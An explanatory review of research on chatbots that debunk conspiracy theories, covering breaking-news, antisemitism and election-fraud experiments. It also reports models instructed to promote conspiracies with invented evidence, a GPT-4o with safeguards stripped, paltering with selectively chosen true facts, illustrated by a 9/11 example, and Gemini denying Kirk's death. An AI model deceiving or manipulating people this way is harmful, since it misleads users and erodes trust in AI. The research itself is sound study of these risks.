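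### Theories a few days old

A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania on 13 July 2024. Another killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. Conspiracy theories spread quickly after both shootings. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes two experiments by Costello and colleagues, one started three days after the Trump shooting and the other six days after the Kirk shooting. In the Trump experiment, 472 of the 789 people held a conspiratorial belief about the shooting, and 1,042 people did in the Kirk experiment. New Atlas reports that the paper has since appeared in the journal PNAS.

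Participants described what they thought had happened and rated an AI-written summary of their view from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to a debunking conversation of at least five rounds, a quarter to a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information, and a quarter to a debate with the AI about cats and dogs. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro after the Trump shooting and Gemini 2.5 Pro after Kirk's death.

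Each model had finished training before the shooting it discussed, so the researchers wrote the known facts into the system prompt. The Trump prompt covered rumours that investigators had already rejected, open questions such as the gunman's motive, and confirmed details such as his name and the time of the first shots. This prompt was the model's only source on the event, whereas the model in the Kirk experiment could also search the web to check facts. The method therefore works even when the model learned nothing about an event in training, as long as somebody collects the known facts and gives them to the model.

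Belief in the participant's own theory fell 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting, and 7.5 points more after Kirk's death (interval 4.6 to 10.4). These effects are roughly half the size of those in 2024.

The two experiments give little support to one possible reason, a shortage of evidence. The Kirk experiment had more facts, a newer model and web search, yet its effect was only half a point larger. The beliefs may also have differed. In 2024 the researchers kept only people with a clear conspiracy theory, but here they also included people whose answers GPT-4o had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. On average, those people rated the existence of a cover-up at just under 50. Some of them may only have suspected that officials had not yet told the public everything, a suspicion that is hard to argue against and quite possibly true.

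### Arguing when little is known

To see how the model had argued, the researchers had GPT-4o label every sentence it wrote with the persuasive strategies used. They compared its labels with the majority view of human coders on 300 sentences and found 92 per cent agreement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most sentences use few of the strategies. Two coders who assigned labels at random, but as often as these coders did, would already agree about 78 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

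κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9175 − 0.7825) ÷ (1 − 0.7825) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A value of 0.62 is good enough for comparing large sets of conversations, but not for trusting the label on any one sentence.

After the Trump shooting, the model used facts, logic or critical thinking in a smaller share of its sentences than in conversations about classic conspiracy theories (9.7 percentage points lower). It more often urged caution while little was known (7.2 points higher), recommended credible sources (6.2 points) and asked open questions (5.2 points), such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?" After Kirk's death, when more information was available, the model argued much as it did about classic theories, but put more emphasis on the harm that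 conspiracy theories do.

These results help explain why belief fell after the Trump shooting, even though an AI without facts had failed in *Just the facts*. Besides facts, that AI's system prompt barred critical thinking and alternative explanations, both of which Gemini could use.

The researchers did not randomly vary the strategies, so they cannot tell which ones worked. They also suggest that believers may have had as little evidence for a plot as the model had against it.

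### The same facts as a list

The conversation lowered belief in people's own theories by 5.6 points more than the fact sheet did in the Trump experiment, and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. By subtraction, the fact sheet alone lowered belief by about 1.4 and 1.0 points. New Atlas, citing Cornell University, therefore calls the chatbot roughly five to seven times as effective.

That ratio is sensitive to small changes because it divides by a number close to zero. If the Kirk fact sheet had lowered belief by 2 points instead of 1, the ratio would have been under 4. The ratio also depends on which question participants answered. When participants in the Trump experiment rated whether there was "a cover-up or conspiracy", the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points and the fact sheet by about 3.8, and the difference was not quite significant.

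The Kirk experiment gives the better comparison between conversation and a fact sheet, because its system prompt and fact sheet contained nearly the same text. Largely the same facts lowered belief much further when the AI presented them in conversation. In the Trump experiment, the system prompt stated there was no evidence of staging, but the fact sheet did not mention the staging theory.

This is partial evidence that answering people's own reasons helps, an effect that *Just the facts* did not test separately. But unlike the fact sheet, the conversation also lasted about seven minutes, included questions and, in the Kirk experiment, let the AI draw on the web.

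The fact sheet did relatively better at restoring trust in the official explanation. After Kirk's death, the conversation raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the cats-and-dogs group, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did. After the Trump shooting, the conversation did not significantly raise trust, perhaps because officials had explained little beyond the security failure.

### When the model denied the killing

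The paper contains no claim-by-claim fact-check, but it reports a serious error. In 37 of the roughly 1,000 debunking conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini told the participant that Kirk had not been killed. The system prompt said he had, and the model could have looked it up. But Kirk was alive in its training data, which apparently outweighed its instructions in these conversations. Knowledge from training can therefore be a handicap when the facts have since changed.

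The researchers kept 34 of these participants in the data, but only seven counted as believers. Most of the others had expressed no conspiracy theory. Perhaps the model treated the assassination itself as the false claim because it had been told to debunk something and had no conspiracy theory to debunk. Excluding these conversations changed each estimate of the immediate effect by at most 0.12 points, so the denials did not produce the overall result. Seven believers are too few to show whether the denials persuaded anyone.

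Breaking news also makes it harder to tell which side is right. In the Trump experiment, the researchers told the model to argue against conspiracy theories while the FBI was still looking for accomplices. "There is no evidence of a wider plot" can be true on the day even if investigators find a plot a month later. A model could then score well on claim-level accuracy while talking people out of a correct suspicion. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may be real conspiracies, and they hope that debunking would fail in those cases, at least if evidence of the plot were available.

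### Carry-over to the next event

The researchers followed up by asking participants about later events instead of their original theory, so nobody knows how long the seven-point effects lasted.

Two months after the first Trump shooting, police arrested a gunman who had been hiding on Trump's property. Of the believers from the first experiment, 270 answered a survey about the new incident. Those who had had a debunking conversation had 0.48 times the comparison group's odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people (interval 0.29 to 0.78). If 60 per cent of the comparison group thought so, their odds would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 0.48 gives odds of 0.72, or about 42 per cent, rather than the 30 per cent that would result from halving the likelihood.

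The researchers preregistered the Kirk follow-up, unlike the Trump experiment, and its results were weaker. About a month after the experiment, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had discussed Kirk's death with the AI were not significantly less conspiratorial about the church shooting than the other groups (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference shrank to 2.3 and lost significance when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

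The follow-up was also too small to be conclusive. If the true effect on general conspiracy beliefs was 2.5 points, close to the lasting change in other theories that the 2024 paper reported, the follow-up had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The evidence for carry-over therefore comes mainly from one small survey about an event that closely resembled the first.

### Antisemitic theories

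Unlike theories about breaking news, theories about Jewish plots are centuries old, and historians have rebutted them at length. Many believers also dislike Jews. If prejudice sustains these beliefs, more evidence should do little to change them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories.

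Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others discussed working from home with it. A third group read a statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it. On average, the debunking conversation weakened even these deeply rooted beliefs by 13.1 points compared with the conversation about working from home (interval 10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 points compared with the statement.

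The bare statement lowered belief by about 4 points, a figure calculated by subtraction. This result also helps test whether participants in these experiments are only being polite. The statement made the researchers' view of the belief obvious but gave no reason to drop it. If participants simply wanted to give the approved answer, the statement should have worked nearly as well as the conversation. However, people may be less inclined to please someone who has just rebuked them than a courteous chatbot, so politeness could still explain some of the conversation's effect.

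Participants' reasons varied so much that a leaflet could hardly have covered them all. For the theory that elites are deliberately replacing white Christians, 60 per cent of the supporting claims came from only one participant each.

The conversation was somewhat less effective for the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, and for those who disliked Jews most. It did not significantly change attitudes to Jews overall, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat. Correcting a factual belief can apparently soften a prejudice, even without the empathetic approach of deep canvassing.

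Some of the effect faded. Among all participants who returned after about five weeks, the researchers estimated that 49 per cent of the immediate change in belief was still present. The averages in the debunking group look better: 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so that

(82.3 − 70.3) ÷ (82.3 − 67.4) ≈ 0.8

of the initial fall remained. Rabb and colleagues explain that the gap arose largely because belief in the control group also drifted down. Since the control group shows what would have happened without the debunking, about half is the safer estimate of how much of the effect lasted.

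### Election fraud

The method has its smallest effects on doubts about the result of the 2020 American presidential election, despite plenty of published evidence against them. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied people with these doubts. The participants were 56 years old on average, and nearly nine in ten had voted for Trump in 2020. GPT-4 Turbo argued against their specific claims, much as in the 2024 experiments.

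In the study that used a cats-and-dogs debate as the control, people's certainty in their own claims fell by 4.4 points (interval about 1.8 to 7.1). Their rating of how likely it was that fraud changed the outcome fell by about 3.6. The supplement prints the second figure as 5.09, apparently because a formatting error multiplied the estimate (3.56) by its standard error (1.43). The printed *p*-value is consistent with 3.56.

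Another study compared the same approach with an AI that contradicted participants but had instructions not to reason with them or offer counterevidence. The evidence-based version lowered participants' certainty in their own claims by 4.1 points more. A version that also tailored its arguments to participants' values did no better.

The role of evidence is less clear for the broader belief that fraud decided the election. In the study with the cats-and-dogs control, an AI told to use neither facts nor reasoning lowered this belief by 2.3 points in the main analysis, but the change was not significant. In the larger preregistered sample, it lowered the belief by 3.3 points, slightly more than the 2.8 points for the evidence-based AI. It did not affect people's certainty in their own claims in either analysis. Evidence thus seems to have been necessary to change belief in the specific claim,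 while contradiction alone may have been enough to shift the general belief a little. Some people may also have adjusted their general rating because they could tell which answer the AI was arguing for.

### Vaccines and climate change

The method should work well on scientific questions, because the evidence is plentiful and people's doubts are often specific. Costello's experiment on HPV vaccination fits this expectation. A personalised conversation was about twice as effective as an official brochure at increasing parents' intention to vaccinate. Because the experiment measured intention rather than belief in a theory, its result cannot be converted into points of belief.

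*Human-AI dialogue research*, by Rand, Pennycook and Costello, also lists a working paper on climate scepticism and inaction, which are different problems. Evidence about the cause of warming may address a sceptic's doubts, but someone who accepts the science and still does nothing may object to the cost or doubt that one person's actions matter. A model could therefore correct a person's belief about the climate without changing what they do.

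### Topic, model or sample

The table compares debunking conversations by the change in people's ratings of their own theory or claim, relative to the comparison group.

| Belief | Model | Sample | Comparison group | Fall in points | Follow-up on the same belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory, 2024 Study 1 (original figures) | GPT-4 Turbo | 774 | Unrelated chat | 16.8 | No significant change after two months |
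| Any theory, 2024 Study 2 (original figures) | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,416 | Unrelated chat | 12.3 | None |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | Unrelated chat | 13.1 | About half remained after five weeks |
| Trump shooting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 | Unrelated chat | 7.0 | None |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 | Unrelated chat | 7.5 | None |
| 2020 election fraud, first study | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,170 | AI that contradicted without reasoning | 4.1 | None listed |
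| 2020 election fraud, second study | GPT-4 Turbo | 598 | Unrelated chat | 4.4 | None listed |

The amount of evidence a model has absorbed cannot be the only thing that matters. Courts and officials had examined the election fraud claims for years before these conversations, yet belief in them changed the least, even less than beliefs about two events that the models had never encountered in training.

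The topic does not fully explain the smaller effect either. Some participants in the 2024 experiments also named fraud in the 2020 election as their theory, and their belief fell by 10.6 points (original figure). The later studies also used GPT-4 Turbo but found a drop of only 4 points, so the difference probably has more to do with the participants. Those in the 2024 experiments had chosen the theory themselves, whereas Hopkins and colleagues recruited conservatives and asked all of them about the election, at a time when Trump was running again. Accepting the AI's argument may have felt like conceding to the other party. But partisanship does not always weaken the effect, which did not reliably differ by party in the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings.

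The antisemitism experiment shows that the method can work with models other than OpenAI's. But no two rows of the table differ only in the model, so the table doesn't show how much the model matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may argue better than Gemini, or it may have had an easier task.

The breaking-event design could isolate the role of evidence. Because the researchers supplied the facts themselves, they could give the model all of them in half of the conversations and only a bare outline in the other half. The topic, model and sample would be the same, so any difference in belief would come from the evidence.

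### Questions instead of facts

The "street epistemologist" chatbot only asks questions, so it needs no evidence. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, users' belief, rated from 0 to 10, fell significantly, but the fall did not differ significantly from that among people who reflected without a chatbot.

This cannot be compared directly with the effects in the table. The researchers compared ratings before and after, and every group did some kind of reflection, so part of the fall may have happened because high ratings tend to drift towards the average. They also chose people who rated a theory from 6 to 9, which left out anyone completely certain.

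Even in this more doubtful group, the chatbot did not significantly change the beliefs of the most conspiracy-minded participants, or of those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that these people were confident they were right. In the 2024 study, by contrast, belief fell by 9.1 points among the tenth of participants who were most inclined to believe conspiracy theories (original figure). The studies measured that inclination differently, but the contrast suggests that committed believers need to hear something they had not considered.

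A chatbot that makes no factual claims cannot make false ones, but it may not leave people better informed. Reflection weakened ordinary beliefs too, so such a chatbot might also make people doubt things that are true.

### Who would choose the conversation

All these effects come from people who had agreed to take a survey, usually for money. The effect on believers in general also depends on how many of them would have such a conversation:

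average change among all believers = share who have the conversation × average change among those who do

If 1 per cent of believers had a conversation that lowered their belief by 12 points, average belief would fall by only 0.12 points. A weaker method that reaches more people can lower the average as much. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 7.5 points and the fact sheet by about 1, so a fact sheet read by eight times as many people would have had a slightly larger total effect.

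According to Masters of Scale's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*, DebunkBot had drawn more than 100,000 unpaid visitors by 2025. But in the website data Dollman analysed, the vast majority of visitors left without finishing a conversation, and those who stayed were unusually educated and mostly leaned Democratic. The visitor numbers are therefore better evidence of curiosity about the chatbot than of believers' willingness to be challenged.

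Some participants quit even though they were being paid. In the Trump experiment, 10 per cent of believers quit after being assigned to the debunking conversation, compared with 2 per cent in the cats-and-dogs group. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, so dropout did not inflate the main estimate. In the Kirk experiment, about 3 per cent quit in each of these two groups, so challenging people's beliefs does not always make them quit.

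Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, advertising them, and asking people whom believers trust to recommend them. They also propose being open about the chatbots' goals and instructions, so that believers are less likely to see the chatbots as part of the plot.

Another option is to take the chatbot to believers. Rand told The Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that debunkbots were "coming soon to X and Facebook", where they would reply underneath posts. Other people reading the comments would see the replies too, so they could reach many who would never visit a debunking website. But someone who has posted a theory in public has a reputation to defend, whereas participants in the experiments could change their minds in private. A single reply also gives the chatbot little chance to learn why the person believes the theory, so the results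 of five-round conversations are a poor guide to how well single replies would work.

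## What happened when the AI argued for conspiracies

In the debunking experiments, the model nearly always argued for the true position, so the results could not show whether truth made it more persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue both for and against conspiracy theories in three experiments with 2,724 American adults, reported in January 2026. When the model was allowed to lie, arguing for the theories raised belief about as much as arguing against them lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote the theories fell by more than half, while its ability to debunk them fell little or not at all.

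### The same kind of belief, argued both ways

People who already believe a theory are poorly suited to this test. Believers in the 2024 experiments started at about 82 on the 100-point scale, so a promoting conversation could have raised their average belief by at most 18 points, while a debunking one could have lowered it by 82. The researchers instead asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explain why they partly believed and partly doubted it. GPT-4o screened out descriptions that showed firm belief or rejection, after people had one chance to try again. Participants then rated a one-sentence summary of the theory, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation.

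The researchers then chose at random whether the model would argue for or against the theory, so the people and their theories were alike on average in the two groups. If the model had chosen its own side, it might have promoted the plausible theories and debunked the silly ones, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of arguing for or against a theory from the effect of the theory itself.

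In the first two experiments, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct GPT-4o to make the most compelling case it could for the conspiracy, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if that helped. The debunking prompt gave the same instructions for arguing against the conspiracy. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the typical conversation lasted five to six minutes. The consent form included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate, which may have made people more careful than they would be with an ordinary chatbot.

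No group had an unrelated conversation, so the persuasive effect here is the change in belief from before the conversation to after it. This makes small differences between promoting and debunking hard to interpret. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, the promoting effect would look one point too small and the debunking effect one point too large.

### What the truth instruction cost

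The table shows how far belief moved towards the side the model argued for, and the average accuracy score that Sonar Pro, the automated fact-checker, gave the model's claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Promoting: points moved | Promoting: accuracy | Debunking: points moved | Debunking: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 13.7 | 70 | 12.1 | 79 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 | 77 | 12.9 | 89 |
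| Standard, with truth instruction | 4.8 | 90 | 11.2 | 91 |

In the first two rows, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them, although its claims were less accurate when it was promoting them. The standard model was nearly as effective at promoting them as the version from which FAR.AI had removed OpenAI's safeguards, so someone who wanted to mislead people with GPT-4o could do so just by instructing it to.

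For the third experiment, the researchers took away the permission to invent evidence and added a truth instruction, telling the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". They also told it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Comparing the standard model with and without this change gives an estimate of what accuracy cost:

- promoting: 11.9 − 4.8 = 7.1 points
- debunking: 12.9 − 11.2 = 1.7 points

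Both figures are uncertain. An interval that the researchers report for another comparison implies that individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With roughly 400 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is then

1.96 × 21 × √(1/407 + 1/409) ≈ 2.9 points

Accuracy therefore made promoting less effective by about 4 to 10 points, while its effect on debunking was somewhere between a gain of about 1 point and a loss of about 5. The researchers call the debunking effects in the three experiments statistically equivalent, but the data only fail to show a difference, and a loss of 4 points would be hard to rule out. The loss for promoting was 5.4 points larger than the loss for debunking, with a margin of about 4, so accuracy probably did weaken promoting more.

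The strict definition compares the most persuasive set-up overall with the most persuasive accurate one, so the result depends on the standard of accuracy. With a minimum score of 85, only the truth-instructed model qualifies for promoting conspiracy theories. The most persuasive set-up overall was the version without safeguards, so requiring accuracy reduces the persuasive effect by 13.7 − 4.8 = 8.9 points. For debunking, the same requirement causes no reduction, because the standard model scored 89 and was also the most persuasive. That model was allowed to lie but rarely did when arguing against conspiracy theories, so the truth instruction made little difference. The version without safeguards made clearly less accurate claims when debunking and was no more persuasive.

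These differences come from comparing separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments. Participants in the third were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two. The researchers treat all the third experiment's results as exploratory because they did not preregister it separately, although they followed the plan for the second. However, debunking worked nearly as well on these participants as on the earlier ones, so a harder-to-persuade sample would not easily explain the pattern.

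The more serious limitation is that nobody tuned any of these models to be as persuasive as possible, so the actual trade-off between persuasion and truth could be larger or smaller.

Conspiracy theories are also not always false. One common topic was the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, a question scientists have not settled. If the model could promote some theories accurately because they were true or partly true, the loss for entirely false ones may be larger than 7 points.

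### Failed attempts and weaker arguments

The truth instruction made the model less effective at promoting conspiracies, because the model sometimes did not argue for them and was less persuasive when it did.

To find the failed attempts, the researchers used an automated measure from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which sorts a model's replies into attempts to persuade, refusals, and answers that do neither. Its judgments agreed with those of human coders 84 per cent of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with each other. Under the truth instruction, GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 85.2 per cent of the promoting conversations. In the other 14.8 per cent, belief fell by 14.4 points (interval 7.9 to 21.0). If *x* is the average effect when the model complied, then

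0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.8

which gives *x* ≈ 8.1 points. Weaker arguments therefore explain 11.9 − 8.1 = 3.8 of the 7.1 lost points, and the failed attempts explain the remaining 3.3.

In the January paper, the researchers describe the result among compliant conversations as a 67 per cent reduction from the standard model. This conflicts with the other figures, because 8.1 is about two thirds of 11.9. The 67 per cent seems to be the share of the effect that remained, which makes the reduction about a third. A revised version, which adds a fourth experiment, supports this reading, as the researchers write there that truth-constrained promotion retained 64 per cent of the standard model's effect and 57 per cent of the effect without safeguards.

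"Refusal" is a slightly misleading name for the failed attempts. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, apparently because it could not build an accurate case for some theories. A more persistent model might have kept arguing for the theory with whatever material it had, so a determined user could perhaps recover some of the 3.3 points.

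The split is approximate because the researchers judged compliance by the model's first substantial reply. A conversation that started by promoting the theory and later turned against it counts as compliant, and such conversations may explain some of the arguments' apparent weakness.

The compliant conversations may also have covered theories with more accurate evidence to support them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers matched them with debunking conversations about theories the model would also have been willing to promote. Promotion was still 3.1 points weaker than debunking, but the interval of 0.1 to 6.1 almost reaches zero. So when GPT-4o could find an accurate case for a conspiracy theory, that case was not much less persuasive than the case against it.

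### Misleading people with true statements

Eight points is a large effect for a model that the researchers had told to be truthful, and whose claims promoting conspiracies scored 90 for accuracy. The researchers think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that recommends an investment fund by saying the fund has "demonstrated strong returns", without mentioning the high risks.

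A model can argue misleadingly for a conspiracy theory using only true statements. To persuade someone that the American government carried out the September 11 attacks, for example, it could truthfully say that a third tower, World Trade Center 7, collapsed that afternoon although no plane had hit it, that for about two seconds it fell as fast as a freely falling object, and that the CIA had an office inside. The model could leave out that debris from the North Tower had set the building on fire, that the fires burned for hours with nobody fighting them, and that federal investigators concluded that the heat had caused the collapse.

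A fact-checker who rates each statement would rate this reply fully accurate, because it misleads by leaving facts out. A listener would notice the omission only if they already knew those facts.

The effect on a listener can be large even if the listener reasons well. Suppose that ten independent facts bear on a theory. Three of them each double the odds that it is true, and the other seven each halve them. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends up with odds of

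2³ × (½)⁷ = 1/16

or a probability of about 6 per cent. Someone who hears only the three favourable facts ends up with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89 per cent. Both have drawn the correct conclusion from what they heard, and neither has heard anything false. The only protection is to suspect that the speaker has selected the facts, and to ask what the others are.

In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations promoting conspiracies, belief still rose by 11.5 points, close to the 11.9 for all of them. The equivalent rise was 10.7 points for the version without safeguards, but only 5.1 for the truth-instructed model. So GPT-4o could make accurate claims and still promote a conspiracy theory almost as effectively. This suggests that the truth instruction did more than remove false claims. Perhaps it also made the model include more context and caveats, or perhaps the most accurate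 standard conversations happened to be about theories with better evidence. These groups contain only about 100 to 130 people each, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. But if the pattern holds, a model that was better at misleading people with true statements could meet a standard for claim-level accuracy while losing much less than 7 points of persuasive effect.

Models may learn to palter without being asked to. Liang and colleagues studied two of Meta's Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards answers people like. Paltering became more frequent and more harmful after this training in their tests, which included a simulated shop where the assistant knew more about the products than the customer did. Because the models were small and older, the results show a possible effect of the training rather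 than how often current chatbots mislead people.

Detecting paltering automatically would require checking whole arguments, which even people find hard. When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to identify paltering and other evasive kinds of language, the raters agreed only slightly more often than chance, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When at least 80 per cent of the raters agreed, an AI judge reached the same verdict every time. An AI judge can therefore detect clear cases, but people may not agree on what counts as misleading in many others.

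### Large changes, ratings and corrections

Promoting and debunking had similar average effects, but debunking more often produced large changes in belief. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of debunking conversations and 8 per cent of promoting ones. The 16 per cent account for at least 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points of the average debunking effect, or about half of it. Promoting moved more people, but by smaller amounts.

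This may be a sign that the truth has an advantage after all. A decisive fact can settle a question, while suspicious details can only make a theory more plausible, and decisive facts usually support the truth. But the limits of the scale could also explain it. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but not rise by 40, so if more participants started above the midpoint than below it, large falls would be more common than large rises for that reason alone.

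In the January paper, the researchers report that participants found the promoting AI more collaborative than the debunking AI, thought its arguments were stronger and more informative, and came away trusting AI more. The revised paper is inconsistent on this point. The researchers repeat the finding in the abstract, but when they pool all the conversations in which a model complied, the debunking AI scores 0.23 standard deviations higher on the ratings and 0.09 higher on trust. Under either result, participants rated the AI only slightly lower, if at all, for misleading them.

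People who trusted AI more moved further towards whichever side the model argued, while frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. The effect also varied by theory. The average results of promoting and debunking differed by 38.7 points for the theory that September 11 was an inside job, but by 18.3 points for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, the American air base that some people associate with aliens.

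For ethical reasons, the researchers could not leave participants with beliefs that the AI had argued them into. After a conversation in which the AI promoted a conspiracy theory, participants read that it might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the previous conversation, including the first AI's secret instructions, and was told to rebut each false claim. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its level at the start of the study.

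A correction can therefore undo this kind of persuasion, at least right away. But this correction had advantages that corrections outside a laboratory seldom have. It reached everyone within minutes, and it came from a model that had access to exactly what the person had heard. Participants had also just confirmed that they had probably been misled, which made the expected answer obvious. In the later experiment, the researchers gave the same kind of correction to people after a debunking conversation. Their belief did not return to its old level, so people were not simply giving up whatever the previous AI had told them.

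Because of the correction, nobody knows whether promoted beliefs would last as long as the debunking effect did in 2024.

### People who are sure of the answer

Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, which left room for belief to move in either direction but may also have hidden an advantage of the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion on questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, all of which have a correct answer. Participants answered the questions, discussed some of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again.

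In their fourth experiment, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The last question each person discussed was one they had answered confidently, and the advisor always disagreed with them, so it argued for the truth when they had been wrong and for a falsehood when they had been right. GPT-5 won people over 78 per cent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 63 per cent of the time when it argued for a wrong one, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Human advisors succeeded 65 per cent of the time with the truth and 33 per cent with a falsehood, a significant difference. The experiment was too small to show that these two gaps differed, so it doesn't establish that AI models are better than people at making falsehoods convincing.

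Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the truth helped only when participants were very confident in their answer. People who are confident and right probably have more reasons that a false argument must overcome than people who are unsure, and Costello and colleagues deliberately studied only unsure people. It might therefore be harder for a model to talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory than to talk a firm believer out of one, even though it was equally persuasive in both directions with people who were unsure.

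These figures may also understate the advantage of the truth. Before the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped six questions on which the AI had most often conceded to the participant. The wrong answers to those questions were presumably the hardest to defend.

Their other results show that people learn little about a model's honesty from talking to it. Some participants had several conversations with an assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others with one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who were told the correct answer after each conversation later followed the honest assistant 67 per cent of the time and the dishonest one 21 per cent. Those who weren't told followed the honest assistant 38 per cent of the time and the dishonest one 48 per cent. Participants in the conspiracy experiments also got no feedback until the correction, and a claim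 about a secret government program is harder to check by reasoning than an answer to a physics problem.

### Four newer models

The first three experiments tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For the fourth, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. All four kept their normal safeguards but were allowed to invent evidence, and three readily promoted conspiracy theories.

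| Model | Promoting: points moved | Debunking: points moved | Promoting conversations in which the model complied | Promoting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82% |

"False" here means a score below 40 from Sonar Pro. The average effect across these three models is about 20 points for both promoting and debunking, so debunking again had no clear advantage when the models were allowed to lie. Both averages are well above GPT-4o's. The newer models may argue better, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation and talked with different participants.

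Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually resisted when the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 per cent. Only 3.6 per cent of its claims were false. Belief fell by an average of 14.0 points (interval 10.6 to 17.4) among the people it was supposed to convince. OpenAI had released a model that acted as if it already had a strict truth instruction. The other three developers had not, so a capable model doesn't acquire this restraint automatically. The researchers used only one kind of promoting prompt, and FAR.AI had trained the safeguards out of GPT-4o, so GPT-5.2 might still comply if someone tried harder.

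Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it rose by only 8.8 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Participants came to believe the theories more without becoming much more willing to say so in public, perhaps because spreading a false story can damage a person's reputation.

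The posts are also at best suggestive evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Someone who raised their belief rating to be agreeable could just as easily have said they would share a supportive post, and few did. But someone might raise a rating to be polite and still be reluctant to endorse a conspiracy theory under their own name, even hypothetically.

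The researchers did not give the newer models a truth instruction, so the estimated 7-point loss in persuasion comes from GPT-4o alone. A more capable model might lose less, because it could draw on more true facts to support a misleading case. The table weakly supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 when it promoted conspiracy theories, and it persuaded people at least as much as either. But the three models differ in too many other ways for this to show that false claims were unnecessary, and Claude might have been more persuasive if it had made more of them.

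## What happens to accuracy when persuasion is maximized

Being accurate seemed to make GPT-4o about 7 points less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, but Costello and colleagues had not tuned it to be as persuasive as possible. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tuned models for persuasion and tested them on political opinions. The prompts and post-training that made the models most persuasive generally made their claims less accurate. However, the false claims seem to have been mostly a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the models were persuasive.

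The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political stances, on subjects such as immigration, housing and taxation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

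GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 conversations, and a version with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100. 81 per cent of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages, and their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.84. All 198 came from one version of GPT-4o, so the automated scores may be less reliable for other models.

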